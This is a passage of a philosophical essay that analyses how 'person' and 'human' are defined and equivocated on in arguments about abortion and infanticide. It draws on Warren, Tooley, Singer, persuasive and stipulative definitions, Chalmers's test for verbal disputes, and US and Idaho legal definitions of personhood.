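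The studies also don't show how people apply the word "person". Wilks and colleagues used "person" in their questions where they meant "human", because they assumed that children would find it easier, so no child had the chance to call a dog a person. Their choice is slight evidence that the two words are interchangeable in everyday English.

*Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* reports that preschool children thought it about equally appropriate to save humans and robots who had behaved well. When the humans and robots had behaved badly, the children thought it more appropriate to save the humans. This could mean that being human protects someone even when they behave badly, which is roughly the sufficiency claim, but it could also mean that children forgive humans more easily.

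Surveys can show that a philosopher is wrong about what most people think, but not that most people are right. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* similarly treats whether people favour humans because of their species as an empirical question, and Singer's claim that species alone can't justify doing so as a moral one.

Evidence about where a judgement comes from might still make us trust it less. Wilks and colleagues suggest that adults' strong preference for humans is partly an ideology picked up from society, perhaps in adolescence. Being learned wouldn't make it false, since people also have to learn that slavery is wrong. The children's answers had influences too. On a scale from about −15 to +15, where positive scores favour humans over dogs, children who were regularly around dogs averaged −2.3 and the others +2.4.

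## Testing the arguments by fixing the definitions

The E.T. and space traveller examples test claims about persons by changing the facts while keeping the meanings of the words fixed. Philosophers can also keep the facts fixed and try different meanings for a word. Although this is a poor way to find out who has a right to life, it is a good way to check whether an argument seems convincing only because a word changes meaning halfway through.

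### Killing innocent human beings

Warren attacks what she calls the traditional argument against abortion:

1. Killing an innocent human being is wrong.
2. Every fetus is an innocent human being.
3. Therefore, killing a fetus is wrong.

She thinks people miss the argument's fault because they switch between the biological and moral senses of "human". We can check this by assigning one of the two senses to the word in each premise, which gives four combinations. An argument is valid if its form guarantees a true conclusion whenever the premises are true.

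| "Human" in premise 1 | "Human" in premise 2 | Valid? | What needs defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Biological | Yes | Premise 1 |
| Moral | Moral | Yes | Premise 2 |
| Moral | Biological | No | A missing premise, the sufficiency claim |
| Biological | Moral | No | Both premises |

If both premises use "human" in the biological sense, the second is a biological claim, which Warren grants. The first then means that it is wrong to kill any innocent member of *Homo sapiens*, whatever its stage of development. Tooley and Singer deny this.

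If both premises use "human" in the moral sense, the first means that it is wrong to kill innocent members of the moral community. Jane English's hypnotised attackers are an exception, because they are innocent members of that community and a passer-by may kill one in self-defence. So the premise isn't quite self-evident, as Warren calls it, but hardly anyone will object if we add "without a strong enough reason". In the moral sense, the second premise means that fetuses have full moral rights, which is what Noonan needs to show.

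If the first premise uses the moral sense and the second uses the biological one, each premise is easy to accept, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Hx still means "x is human" (in the biological sense) and Px "x is a person" (in the moral sense), while Fx means "x is a fetus" and Wx "it is wrong to kill x". Leaving innocence aside, the premises are ∀x(Px → Wx) and ∀x(Fx → Hx), and the conclusion is ∀x(Fx → Wx). The argument "All squares have four sides, and all spaniels are dogs, so all spaniels have four sides" has the same form. Adding the missing premise, ∀x(Hx → Px), that every human being is a person, makes the argument valid, but anyone who adds it has to defend it.

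Nobody would choose the last combination on purpose. Its premises are that it is wrong to kill innocent members of our species and that fetuses have full moral standing. Both are controversial, and the argument's form doesn't allow us to conclude from them that killing fetuses is wrong. Yet either premise would support that conclusion without the other, the first once we add that fetuses belong to our species, and the second because full moral standing includes a right to life.

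### Does the argument beg the question?

Warren says that if "human" keeps the same sense throughout, one of the premises is "question-begging". *Mary Anne Warren*, a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, gives the same analysis but calls the premise "questionable", which is a milder criticism. A questionable premise needs support, whereas nobody would have a reason to accept a question-begging premise without already accepting the conclusion.

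Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must also reject at least one premise. So if an argument begged the question whenever opponents rejected a premise, every valid argument about a disputed matter would beg the question.

On the biological reading, the traditional argument needn't beg the question. A woman might believe that it is wrong to kill innocent members of our species, thinking of prisoners, refugees and hospital patients but never of embryos. If she then learns in a biology class that a human embryo is a living member of the species, the argument gives her a new reason to oppose abortion. She might instead decide that her principle was too broad, but people can respond to any valid argument by giving up a premise.

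There are also ways to defend the principle without mentioning abortion. *Warren on persons*, notes from a class at Pomona College, records one student's suggestion that people may be valuable because God created them, so their other valuable features wouldn't matter. According to the notes, we would also need some way of knowing that God created all the other biological humans and that they deserve different treatment from the rest of creation. That is a lot to establish, but the argument doesn't presuppose any view about fetuses.

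The moral reading is more vulnerable to Warren's charge. Someone who says that fetuses have full moral rights has almost said already that killing them is wrong. Lee could support the premise with his argument about rational nature, but then the three lines above would add little to that argument.

The same test applies to Warren's own argument that fetuses don't have full moral rights, because only persons have such rights and fetuses are not persons. If "person" has the descriptive sense in both premises, she needs to defend the first premise, and if it has the moral sense in both, she needs to defend the second. If it has the moral sense in the first and the descriptive sense in the second, the argument is invalid unless she adds that only beings with certain mental capacities have a person's moral standing.

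The Pomona notes discuss whether Warren gives any reason to accept her criteria to her opponents, who think that belonging to the human species is sufficient for having moral rights. She mostly says that the criteria are obvious. This doesn't strictly beg the question, because someone might find them obvious before thinking about abortion. But it leaves her in roughly the same position as a defender of the traditional argument who finds it obvious that killing any innocent human being is wrong.

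### Three imagined definitions

A better definition may not do what these premises fail to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) uses an invented word, "raimex", meaning a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, to illustrate what a definition can achieve. The definition makes it certain that raimexes are rational, without our having to observe one. But it doesn't settle whether a newborn baby is a raimex, which depends on facts about babies, or whether killing a raimex is wrong, which is a moral question.

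Now imagine that everyone adopted one of the following definitions tomorrow, and that nothing else changed.

| Imagined definition | True by definition | Moral premise still needed to show that killing embryos is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Human" means "rational animal" | Every human is rational, and every human is an animal | It is wrong to kill rational animals |
| "Person" means "member of *Homo sapiens*" | Every human being is a person, and every person is a human being | It is wrong to kill members of *Homo sapiens* |
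| "Person" means "holder of a right to life" | Every person has a right to life | Embryos have a right to life |

The first definition, an ancient one, makes E.T. human, assuming that he is an animal, so he is no longer a counterexample to the claim that every person is human. God and angels are still counterexamples for those who believe in them, because they are persons but not animals. The claim that every human being is a person becomes true by definition only if "person" is used in the descriptive sense and being rational is enough to be a person in that sense. If "person" is used in the moral sense, the claim still needs an argument that every rational animal has a right to life.

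The definition also leaves Boethius's ambiguity in place. Embryos and newborns are human if "rational" describes their kind, but not if it means "able to reason now". On the second reading, the premise in the table doesn't cover killing them. Parents who read in a new dictionary that newborns aren't human would learn nothing about their baby. To conclude that anyone may kill the baby, one would also need the premise that only beings who can reason have a right to life, which is as hard to defend under the new definition as under the old one.

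The second definition makes both claims in this debate true. It makes humanism true, but only trivially, because "every human being is a person" now means that every member of the species is a member of the species. Cushing's students could agree that E.T. isn't a person in this sense and still think that killing him would be as bad as murder. They would need another word for the standing they think he shares with us. Anyone who wants to protect embryos still needs the premise that it is wrong to kill members of *Homo sapiens*, which is the first premise of the traditional argument in its biological reading.

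Tooley used the third definition in 1972. Its advantage is that it makes neither claim trivial, so Noonan could accept it without conceding anything. He and Tooley could then agree on what being a person involves and argue about which beings qualify. Under this definition, killing a person is almost by definition wrong unless something outweighs the right to life. It doesn't follow from the definition that we may kill anything that isn't a person. The Pomona notes point out that, except with common insects, we usually expect a better reason for killing something than that it was in our way.

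### Calling a tail a leg

Giving a word a new meaning can show that a sentence isn't a truth of logic, since a truth of logic stays true however we interpret its non-logical words. If "human being" means "fish" and "person" means "bird", then "Every human being is a person" is false, so logic alone doesn't guarantee it. But this doesn't show that some human being isn't a person in the ordinary senses of those words. Similarly, "no bachelor is married" is false if "bachelor" means someone with a first degree, but that doesn't show that any bachelor in the ordinary sense is married.

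Reinterpreting a word also can't show that a claim *could* have been false. Many philosophers think that water is H₂O in every possible case, even though the sentence "water is H₂O" would be false if "water" meant "gin". To refute the strict sufficiency claim, one needs a possible human being who isn't a person, without changing the meaning of either term.

Similarly, showing that an argument has an invalid form doesn't show that its premises could be true while its conclusion is false. "Rex is a spaniel, so Rex is a dog" has an invalid form, since "Rex is a cat, so Rex is a dog" has the same form. But if Rex is a spaniel, he must be a dog. The traditional argument might be like that when "human" changes its sense between the premises. If every possible human being has full moral standing, the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false. So Warren's objection defeats the argument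 as a proof, but a defender can reply by stating the missing premise and arguing for it.

An old riddle asks how many legs a dog has if you call its tail a leg. The answer is four, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one. (In the version that *Lincoln quote sourced* (2007) traces to Abraham Lincoln, a boy says "five" about his calf and gets the same correction.)

Kocurek, Jerzak and Rudolph (2020), in *Against Conventional Wisdom*, explain the usual reasoning behind the answer with two sentences:

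- If "water" referred to gasoline, water would fuel fire.
- If "water" referred to gasoline, "water fuels fire" would be true.

The first sentence seems false, because using a word differently wouldn't change the chemistry of water. The second is true, because people could have used the word differently. In its final clause, the first sentence *uses* the word "water" to talk about water, while the second only *mentions* the word, in quotation marks. When we describe an imagined situation, we normally keep our own meanings even if the people in it speak differently. As the American philosopher Saul Kripke put it, "we use English with our meanings and our references".

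If "person" meant "member of *Homo sapiens*", "E.T. is not a person" would be true. It doesn't follow that E.T. would lack the standing of a person, or that killing him would be any less wrong. Einheuser discusses a similar example in *Counterconventional Conditionals*. It would be absurd to say that Africa would have had no mountains if our conventions had been suitably different, since the way we talk doesn't affect its landscape.

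Many philosophers conclude from such examples that although our conventions settle what a sentence means, whether it is true depends on what the world is like. The philosopher Brett Topey reports that most of his colleagues think this decisively refutes the idea that convention alone can make anything true, although they have rarely stated the argument precisely.

### Pluto

Kocurek and colleagues think the usual reasoning about the riddle rests on a false generalisation. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" to require that a planet clear its orbital neighbourhood. Pluto doesn't, since its orbit crosses that of Neptune, which is 10,000 times more massive. Suppose someone who accepts the new definition says that the solar system would have dozens of planets if Pluto were a planet. The speaker means that a definition loose enough to include Pluto would also include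 many similar objects, and isn't predicting what would happen if Pluto cleared its orbit. So "planet" in this sentence doesn't have the speaker's usual meaning.

They find the same shift in reports of what people think. "She thinks Pluto is a planet" needn't mean that she is mistaken about its orbit. The same caution applies to the literature on persons. If someone who uses "person" for any member of the human species reports that Tooley thinks newborns aren't persons, readers shouldn't infer that Tooley doubts newborns are human.

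Conditionals like the one about Pluto are also common in moral arguments. Someone who says "If chimpanzees were persons, dolphins would be too" may be objecting that a proposed standard covers more animals than its supporters want. That is a fair argument about consistency, and making it doesn't require believing that chimpanzees are persons.

If Kocurek and colleagues are right, "five" is a correct answer to the riddle on one reading, but the dog still doesn't gain a limb to walk on. Similarly, New Mexico's legislature declared Pluto a planet whenever it passes overhead through the state's night skies, but the declaration didn't change Pluto itself. When the meaning of a word shifts inside a sentence, the sentence may become true, but it then makes a different claim from the one people were disputing.

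Noonan and Tooley both treat being a person, or "human" in Noonan's moral sense, as what gives someone a right to life. If they replaced these terms with "has a right to life", they would still disagree about newborns. Their dispute therefore seems to be about more than how to use a word, unlike the one about Pluto. Kocurek and colleagues allow for this kind of dispute, in which two people agree about the role of a word like "right" in moral life but disagree about what fits that role.

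The law is a partial exception, because legal definitions can have practical effects. If a statute protects every "person" and a court extends the word to fetuses, fetuses gain legal protection they didn't have, because other people have to act on the court's decision. Whether fetuses *ought* to have that protection is a separate question, which the court can't answer by consulting its own definition.

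### Definitions that prove something new

None of the three imagined definitions could settle who may be killed, because a definition should explain a word without letting us prove new claims that don't use that word. Logicians call this rule conservativeness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, we shouldn't be able to discover new facts about the moon merely by stipulating what a word means.

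To state the rule more exactly, let T be everything we accepted before the definition, D the definition, and A any sentence that doesn't contain the new word. If T and D together prove A, then T alone must prove A.

A definition that simply equates a new word with an old phrase satisfies this rule. Suppose that "person" is a new word meaning "member of *Homo sapiens*", and that someone uses it in a proof that killing embryos is wrong. If we replace "person" with "member of *Homo sapiens*" throughout the proof, the definition becomes the trivially true statement that all and only members of *Homo sapiens* are members of *Homo sapiens*. The proof still works, and its conclusion is unchanged because it never contained the word "person". The other premises are therefore enough to establish the conclusion without the definition. If they don't include or imply a moral claim about killing members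 of the species, the definition can't add one.

Some definitions break the rule. Belnap (1993), in *On Rigorous Definitions*, imagines a gang member called Wordsmith who introduces the word "noid" with two announcements. The guys across Divider Street, he tells his friends, are noids without exception, and every noid is a born loser. Although he seems only to be explaining a word, his friends can now infer that all the guys across the street are born losers, a conclusion that doesn't contain the word "noid".

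Someone could introduce "person" in the same way:

- Every member of *Homo sapiens* is a person: ∀x(Hx → Px).
- It is wrong to kill any person: ∀x(Px → Wx).

It follows that it is wrong to kill any member of *Homo sapiens*, ∀x(Hx → Wx), and this conclusion does not contain the word "person". The other side can do the same. If it is part of the meaning of "person" that beings with none of Warren's five traits are not persons and that only persons have full moral rights, then beings with none of the traits lack full moral rights. In each case the supposed definition contains a moral claim that opponents reject.

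Warren thinks people who make the traditional argument switch between two senses of "human", but Wertheimer's account of how people talk about abortion suggests that many of them use "human being" in a single sense that works like "noid". They apply it to creatures on biological grounds and infer from it that killing those creatures is wrong. Their argument would then be valid, but they would still need to give an opponent a reason to accept a word that links those grounds to that conclusion.

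Whether such a definition does harm depends on what people already believe. Belnap notes that if the gang already accepted that everyone across the street was a born loser, "noid" would add nothing. Similarly, people who already think it wrong to kill any member of our species can safely use "person" according to the two rules above. But using those rules in a debate with Tooley would assume the point at issue.

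Belnap calls it "bad manners" to hide new claims in a definition. He accepts making an assertion while introducing a word, as long as the assertion is explicit. His remedy is to separate the two. Wordsmith should first assert that the guys across the street are born losers, so that someone can ask for his evidence, and then introduce whatever word he likes.

Another of Belnap's examples shows that a concealed assertion needn't be moral. The astronomer Le Verrier introduced "Vulcan" as the name of the planet responsible for certain astronomical anomalies. His definition assumed that there was such a planet, but there wasn't, and the theory of relativity later explained the anomalies. Someone might define personhood as "the property that makes it wrong to kill us". That definition assumes that there is exactly one such property, even though it sounds neutral between Noonan and Tooley. Killing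 an adult may be wrong for several reasons, including the victim's desires, the loss of a valuable future and the grief of others, and some of those reasons may apply to beings to which the others don't.

The rule of conservativeness is simplest to apply to a new word, but "person" is an old one, and people already believe that killing persons is wrong. If they keep that belief and adopt the definition "member of *Homo sapiens*", they can derive that killing embryos is wrong. But they accepted the belief under the old meaning of "person", so they have changed the word's meaning between premises, just as Warren says people do with "human". After redefining "person", they need to check each belief they used the word to express and see whether they still have reason to hold it in the new sense.

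## Redefining "person" and "human"

No definition can settle whom we may kill, but anyone writing about the question has to use "person" and "human" in some sense, and some choices cause more confusion than others. A stipulative definition states how a speaker will use a word, not how other people use it, so nobody can refute it by citing a dictionary. Readers can still object that it misleads them, or that the speaker doesn't stick to it.

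### Tooley's and Singer's stipulations

In his 1972 argument about infanticide, Tooley used "X is a person" to mean exactly "X has a (serious) moral right to life". He wanted a purely moral concept that would not describe a being's mind or body. He thought philosophers who used the word in a moral sense more often applied it to anything that has rights. His own sense was narrower, because he believed that a being such as a kitten could have a right not to be tortured without having a right to life.

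Tooley had two complaints about writers who use "person" and "human being" interchangeably. The first was that this covertly helps opponents of abortion. A defender of early abortion who denies that a fetus is a person must then say that it isn't a human being, which sounds like a mistake about biology. The second was that the habit had misled philosophers. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a famous defence of abortion, was inclined to accept that a fetus becomes "a human person" well before birth, since by the tenth week it has a face, limbs, fingers, toes and detectable brain activity. Tooley asked what such physiological features have to do with being a person.

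Tooley's second complaint was that the habit makes a moral disagreement look factual. If the question is whether a fetus is human, one side seems to have its facts wrong. Wertheimer had said that the dispute is about a matter of fact, in the same sense that it is a fact that slaves were human beings. Tooley thought the cases differed. Most people would agree that nobody should enslave a creature that has experiences, can think and use language, and has harmed no one. That principle settles the question of slavery, but no principle with such wide support settles the question of abortion. He therefore divided "Is the fetus a person?" into a moral question, about which properties give a being a right to life, and a factual one, about whether a fetus at a given stage has them.

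This division is useful, and it doesn't commit anyone to the capacity view, because someone could answer the moral question with "belonging to *Homo sapiens*". But Tooley's first complaint also applies to his choice of word. "A newborn is not a person" sounds monstrous to people who use "person" in its everyday sense, which makes his conclusion harder to accept. He could have written "has a right to life" throughout without weakening his argument, since he defines "is a person" to mean the same thing.

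Tooley suggested replacing "human" with "member of the species *Homo sapiens*", and Singer does this in *Practical Ethics*. Singer distinguishes two senses of "human being". The first is biological, and we can check whether it applies by examining chromosomes. The second comes from Joseph Fletcher's "Indicators of Humanhood", a list that includes self-awareness, self-control, a sense of the past and the future, concern for others and curiosity. We mean something like this second sense when we praise someone as "a real human being". An embryo is human only in the biological sense.

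Singer says we can't show that abortion is immoral by choosing the biological sense of "human", or that it is acceptable by choosing Fletcher's. He sets "human" aside and uses "person" to mean a rational and self-aware being, taking these characteristics to be the core of Fletcher's list. He warns that this may mislead people who use "person" to mean "human being".

So Singer's "person" describes a kind of mind, while Tooley's attributes a right. It is easy to slide from one to the other:

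1. A newborn is not a person. (In Singer's sense, this means that it isn't rational and self-aware.)
2. Nothing that is not a person has a serious right to life. (In Tooley's sense, this is true by definition.)
3. Therefore, a newborn has no serious right to life.

The conclusion doesn't follow, and the same switch between meanings of "person" can produce an absurd result in the other direction. Someone who is sure that newborns have a right to life could call them persons in Tooley's sense, add that persons in Singer's sense are rational and self-aware, and conclude that newborns are rational and self-aware.

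Neither Tooley nor Singer makes this mistake. Tooley offers his argument about rights and desires. Singer divides the belief in the sanctity of human life into two claims, that killing a member of our species is especially serious and that killing a person is especially serious, and examines them separately. A reader can adopt Singer's vocabulary and still reject his reasons for accepting the second claim. The mistake is more likely when someone quotes "newborns are not persons" without the definition.

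### Persuasive definitions

Words such as "person", "human" and "murder" describe things and also express approval or disapproval. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson used the term "persuasive definition" for a redefinition that tries to redirect people's attitudes by changing what a familiar word describes while keeping its emotional force.

*Persuasive Definitions* (Macagno and Walton, 2008) reproduces Stevenson's best-known example, in which two people, A and B, discuss a man they know. A says he is "definitely lacking in culture", because he has had little formal education, speaks in rough sentences and makes only obvious literary references. B accepts most of this but calls such things "the empty shell of culture". B says that culture in the "true and full sense" means imaginative sensitivity and originality, and that the man has both. B wants A to give the man the admiration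 that normally goes with the word "cultured". Words like "true" and "real" are often a sign that someone is redefining a word in this way.

Stevenson also described the reverse, a "quasi-definition", which changes the feeling attached to a word but not what the word applies to. If people accepted Teichman's suggestion that speciesism might be a good "ism", like patriotism, "speciesist" would still describe the same people but would no longer be an accusation.

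Such definitions needn't be dishonest. According to CNRS's *Persuasive Definition*, both speakers in Stevenson's example are trying to persuade. The first uses a traditional definition to deny that the man is cultured, and the second uses a newer one to say that he is, but Stevenson presents only the second as persuading. Both sides of the debate over "person" are also trying to persuade, and neither can claim to be merely reporting what the word means. Those who think it means "human being" can cite a dictionary, but so can Singer, who finds "a self-conscious or rational being" among the current meanings in the Oxford Dictionary.

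Pruś and Aberdein (2022), in *Is Every Definition Persuasive?*, call a definition persuasive if someone offers it to support a claim in a discussion and there is an alternative definition. On this account, whether a definition is persuasive depends on how people use it, not on its wording. They doubt that anyone could easily find a persuasive use for the definition of a full English breakfast. They propose four rules for judging definitions in a discussion:

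1. Treat the definition as an argument.
2. Place the burden of proof on the person who offers it.
3. Require a sufficient reason for replacing the existing meaning.
4. Ask whether the context allows persuasive definitions.

For the first rule, Macagno and Walton explain how the argument usually goes. Someone first classifies a thing as an X because it has a certain property and anything with that property counts as an X. They then appeal to values, saying that X is good or bad and that this is a reason to support or oppose something. A critic can ask what evidence there is that the thing has the property, and whether the link between the property and X rests only on a doubtful assumption about how people use words.

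### A definition from each side

Mazilu (2010), in *Persuasive Definitions In Ethical Argumentation On Abortion*, analyses definitions that campaigners and writers have used. Pope John Paul II defined abortion as "the deliberate and direct killing" of a human being in the first phase of its existence, and complained that phrases like "interruption of pregnancy" hide its "true nature". A pro-choice definition of the fetus as "a mass of tissues, a product of conception", and not a baby, comes from a list called *39 Pro-choice Arguments and Their Refutation*, so an opponent may have chosen the wording. But Thomson similarly called a very early embryo a "clump of cells" and said that it was no more a person than an acorn is an oak tree.

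Set out as Macagno and Walton suggest, the two arguments look roughly like this:

| Step | John Paul II | The pro-choice list |
|---|---|---|
| Property | An embryo is a new human life, separate from its parents' lives | A fetus consists of tissue and is the product of conception |
| Classification | Any such life is a human being | Anything like that is not a baby |
| Value | Killing a human being is a terrible crime | Ending a pregnancy without killing a baby is not a crime |

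Both sides can accept that an embryo or fetus has the property in question. John Paul II's classification is also reasonable if "human being" is meant biologically, but then the last step needs the same defence as the first premise of the traditional argument that Warren attacks.

The classification in the pro-choice list is plainly wrong. A newborn also consists of tissue and is the product of conception, so those properties can't show that something isn't a baby. A defender of abortion would do better to mention a difference between an early fetus and a newborn, such as the capacity to feel.

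The second rule is that each side should support its definition. Mazilu isn't quite fair to say that John Paul II stipulates, without any argument, that a fetus is a human being from conception. In the passage Mazilu quotes, John Paul II argues that fertilisation begins a life which is neither the father's nor the mother's, and he appeals to genetics. But these reasons support only the biological part of his case. The list includes comparisons of a fetus to an acorn and to the design of a house. But a design never grows into a house by itself, and someone who thinks a fetus is a very young human being will say that it is more like a seedling than an acorn.

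Under the third rule, each side has to justify departing from ordinary usage. The dictionaries Mazilu quotes mostly define abortion as ending a pregnancy, which is closer to the pro-choice list. But they define a fetus as an unborn or developing human, and one calls it a baby before birth, which is closer to the Pope's usage. The Pope rejects the milder phrase on the grounds that it hides how serious abortion is, but he can't use that reason against people who doubt that it is so serious. The pro-choice list gives no good reason for denying that a fetus is an unborn baby.

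Both texts pass the fourth rule more easily, because readers of a papal letter or a list of campaign arguments expect the writer to take sides. Readers could reasonably object to either definition in a medical textbook, or as the first premise of a philosophical argument about whether fetuses are persons.

### "E.T. is really human"

People can also redefine a word to protect a claim from a counterexample. Suppose a woman says that only human beings can be persons, but agrees that killing E.T. would be murder. She could defend her claim by saying that E.T. is *really* human, because he thinks, feels and makes friends as we do. Sapontzis gave a similar answer about the Vulcans of *Star Trek*.

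Philosophers call this the "No True Scotsman" move, after an example from Antony Flew. In a common version, a man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he hears of one who does, he replies that no *true* Scotsman does. He can now keep his claim whatever anyone discovers, but it no longer describes what people from Scotland eat.

The woman's sentence also still holds, but it now means that only beings with minds like ours can be persons, and Warren could accept something close to that.

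If she also believes that every human being is a person, that belief no longer applies to newborns under the redefinition, because they don't yet have minds like ours. She could instead count a being as human if it either belongs to *Homo sapiens* or has a mind like ours. This broader definition covers babies and E.T., and lets her say that all and only "human beings" are persons. But she would then agree with those who think that every member of our species is a person and that other beings could be too.

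It would be worse if she used the broad sense when discussing E.T. and the biological sense when discussing chimpanzees. She could then dismiss an intelligent chimpanzee because it isn't one of our species, after admitting that E.T. doesn't need to be. Pruś and Aberdein mention that arguments of this type are called "motte and bailey", after a kind of medieval castle. Its defenders retreat to a tower that is easy to hold, then return to the more desirable land around it when the attackers have gone.

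Carruthers's case of the two human species showed that a reply like hers is not always a trick. We can ask whether the speaker would have explained the word the same way before hearing the counterexample, and whether she sticks to that explanation afterwards.

The claim that every human being is a person needs the same scrutiny, because its defenders can save it by denying that an apparent counterexample is human. Wertheimer does something like this when he makes an exception for "monstrosities", and so does Lee when he excludes the brain-dead. Lee's exclusion is easier to defend because it follows from a general theory that he also applies to embryos. But he should still tell readers that he has changed the meaning of "human".

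### Dropping the word

Mazilu thinks rival definitions make the abortion dispute impossible to resolve. But people can stop using the disputed words for a while and see what they still disagree about. The philosopher David Chalmers turns this into a general test in *Verbal Disputes*.

He begins with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? That depends on whether "going round" means being first to the north of it, then to the east, south and west, or being first in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once people see this, they have nothing left to argue about.

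Most disputes are harder to sort out because people can't define their words so neatly. Chalmers therefore suggests banning the disputed word. The two sides then try to state, without it, some part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they can, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and if they can't, it probably was.

Alternatively, they can replace the word with a separate term for each definition. Let "person₁" mean a rational and self-aware being, as in Singer, and "person₂" a being with a serious right to life, as in Tooley. Hardly anyone thinks that newborns are persons₁. People disagree instead about whether newborns are persons₂, and whether a being has to be a person₁ to be a person₂.

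Chalmers points out that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and real between another. "Newborns are persons" is a good example. Wertheimer would have almost nothing left to dispute with the people who told him that babies become persons only later if none of them could use the word "person".

The test gives a different result for Wertheimer and Tooley. Tooley calls it "a wild contention" that newborns are indubitably persons. If they stop using "person", they still disagree about whether parents may have an unwanted newborn killed painlessly in its first week. In 1971, a year before Tooley's paper appeared, Wertheimer noted that some societies practise infanticide but said that their members were not parties to the abortion dispute.

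A sceptic might say that this remaining disagreement is also verbal, because Tooley and his opponents use "wrong" differently. If they ban "wrong" and "right to life" too, they can still ask whether anyone ought to stop the parents. If they also ban "ought" and every other moral word, they may have no way to state a disagreement, since they could agree on all the facts about the baby's brain and behaviour.

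Chalmers treats this as an exception to his test. Some concepts, perhaps including the moral "ought", may be so basic that we can't express a dispute about them in simpler terms. He calls these "bedrock" disputes. He relies on intuition to say that moral disputes are not merely verbal, but people's behaviour supports him. The two sides in the squirrel case have no reason to act differently from each other, whereas Tooley would let the parents go free and most of his opponents would have them arrested.

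The test can also show that an agreement is only verbal. Wertheimer describes defenders of abortion who grant that a fetus is a human being but mean only that it could become one, or that it isn't the fetus of a dog or cat. If these defenders and an opponent of abortion stop using "human being" and discuss when someone may kill the fetus, they will soon find that they disagree.

Chalmers doubts that anything important depends on whether person₁ or person₂ is *really* a person, once everyone has settled what is true of each. If we want to know which sense is more common in English, a linguist could tell us.

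### Improving the concept

We can also ask what a word *ought* to mean. Chalmers thinks this matters because people are not ideal reasoners, and the accepted meaning of a word affects which questions they ask and which inferences they find natural. He mentions the American philosopher Sally Haslanger, whose "ameliorative" (improving) project asks what practical role words such as "gender" and "race" play for us and which meanings would best fill that role. Chalmers suggests that someone might argue about "free will" in the same way. If the phrase mainly encourages cruel punishments, that might be a reason to define it so strictly that nobody has free will.

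Using "person" both morally and descriptively encourages the slide from Singer's descriptive sense to Tooley's moral one. There is a good practical case for keeping "person" for the moral sense in public debate and using "rational and self-aware being" for the descriptive one. People who hear that their relative "is not a person" will usually take it as a moral judgement anyway. This change would make the debate clearer without favouring either side, because it leaves open which beings are persons.

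A definition that specifies which beings are persons is harder to justify. Someone might propose that "person" should cover every member of our species because letting people make exceptions is dangerous. *Practical Ethics* discusses an argument of this kind. The boundary of our species is sharp, while self-awareness comes in degrees. If we allow that some severely disabled human beings have no higher status than animals, we may go on to deny rights to social misfits, and finally to anyone we dislike.

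Singer replies that he wants to raise the status of animals, not lower that of any human being. If we fear a slippery slope, he says, we could give basic rights to every being that can feel. He also cites studies showing that violent criminals are likely to have abused animals when they were young, so treating animals badly might also put human beings at risk. He admits that this is speculative, but he thinks the slippery slope argument is too.

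Even if the danger is real, it gives us only a reason to *treat* every human being as a person. A hospital might sensibly forbid its staff to judge which patients count, because they could judge badly or selfishly, but that wouldn't show that every patient has a right to life for their own sake. An animal campaigner could similarly argue that "person" should cover chimpanzees because people would then treat them better, but would first have to show that chimpanzees deserve better treatment. Both arguments for redefining "person" depend on a moral claim that the other side may reject.

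Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, says that anyone who redefines an old word must make clear which theory the new definition comes from and justify the change. The new sense should also keep some core of the old one, and if an argument depends on the new sense, the speaker should explain why the argument needs the old word and not a new one. He applies this to radical feminists who define rape as any intercourse that the woman did not initiate out of genuine desire. He concludes that they may use this definition if they carefully explain the theory behind it, but not if their listeners think they mean rape in the usual sense.

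By this standard, Singer's definition is legitimate. He announces it, keeps a core that goes back to Locke, and can cite earlier use as his reason for not inventing a word. An activist who says "this laboratory kills persons" and means rational animals may be using Singer's definition, but would mislead an audience that takes this to mean people are being murdered. A campaigner who says that a clinic kills persons and means embryos would likewise mislead an audience that understands "person" in Singer's sense. Aberdein is less worried about the slogans "pro-life" and "pro-choice", which he thinks are just efficient public relations and unlikely to mislead anyone.

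### Definitions in law

Legislators often have to define "person" while the moral argument is still going on. In 2002, the US Congress added section 8 to title 1 of the United States Code, so that the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in federal laws and regulations include every infant member of *Homo sapiens* who is born alive, at any stage of development. An infant counts as born alive if, once completely outside the mother, it breathes, has a beating heart or a pulsing umbilical cord, or definitely moves its voluntary muscles. This test doesn't require any ability to reason, now or later, so a newborn with anencephaly who meets it is a person wherever a federal law uses the word.

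That settles how officials and judges must read federal law. It doesn't refute Tooley's view of newborns, because he was asking what rights they have apart from the law and whether the law ought to protect them. Nor does it make being human necessary for being a person, because Congress wrote only that "person" *includes* these infants. Under Section 1 of the same title, "person" also includes corporations. Congress left the status of fetuses open as well. Section 8 expressly does not affirm, deny, expand or contract any legal right that a member of our species has before being born alive.

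Some states have instead used definitions to exclude beings. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. While it is in force, an Idaho court can't hold an AI program responsible as a legal person, which Leibo and colleagues suggest a court might do, and Idaho can't make a river a person, as New Zealand did. But the law doesn't reserve personhood for humans, since corporations are still legal persons in Idaho.

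The Idaho legislature could pass this law without finding out whether a machine can think or feel, so the law isn't evidence either way. If engineers built a machine with a mind like E.T.'s, it would not be a legal person in Idaho, and someone who destroyed it might be guilty only of damaging property. Destroying it could still be as bad as murder if a being with such a mind has a right to life, which the legislature can't decide by defining a word.
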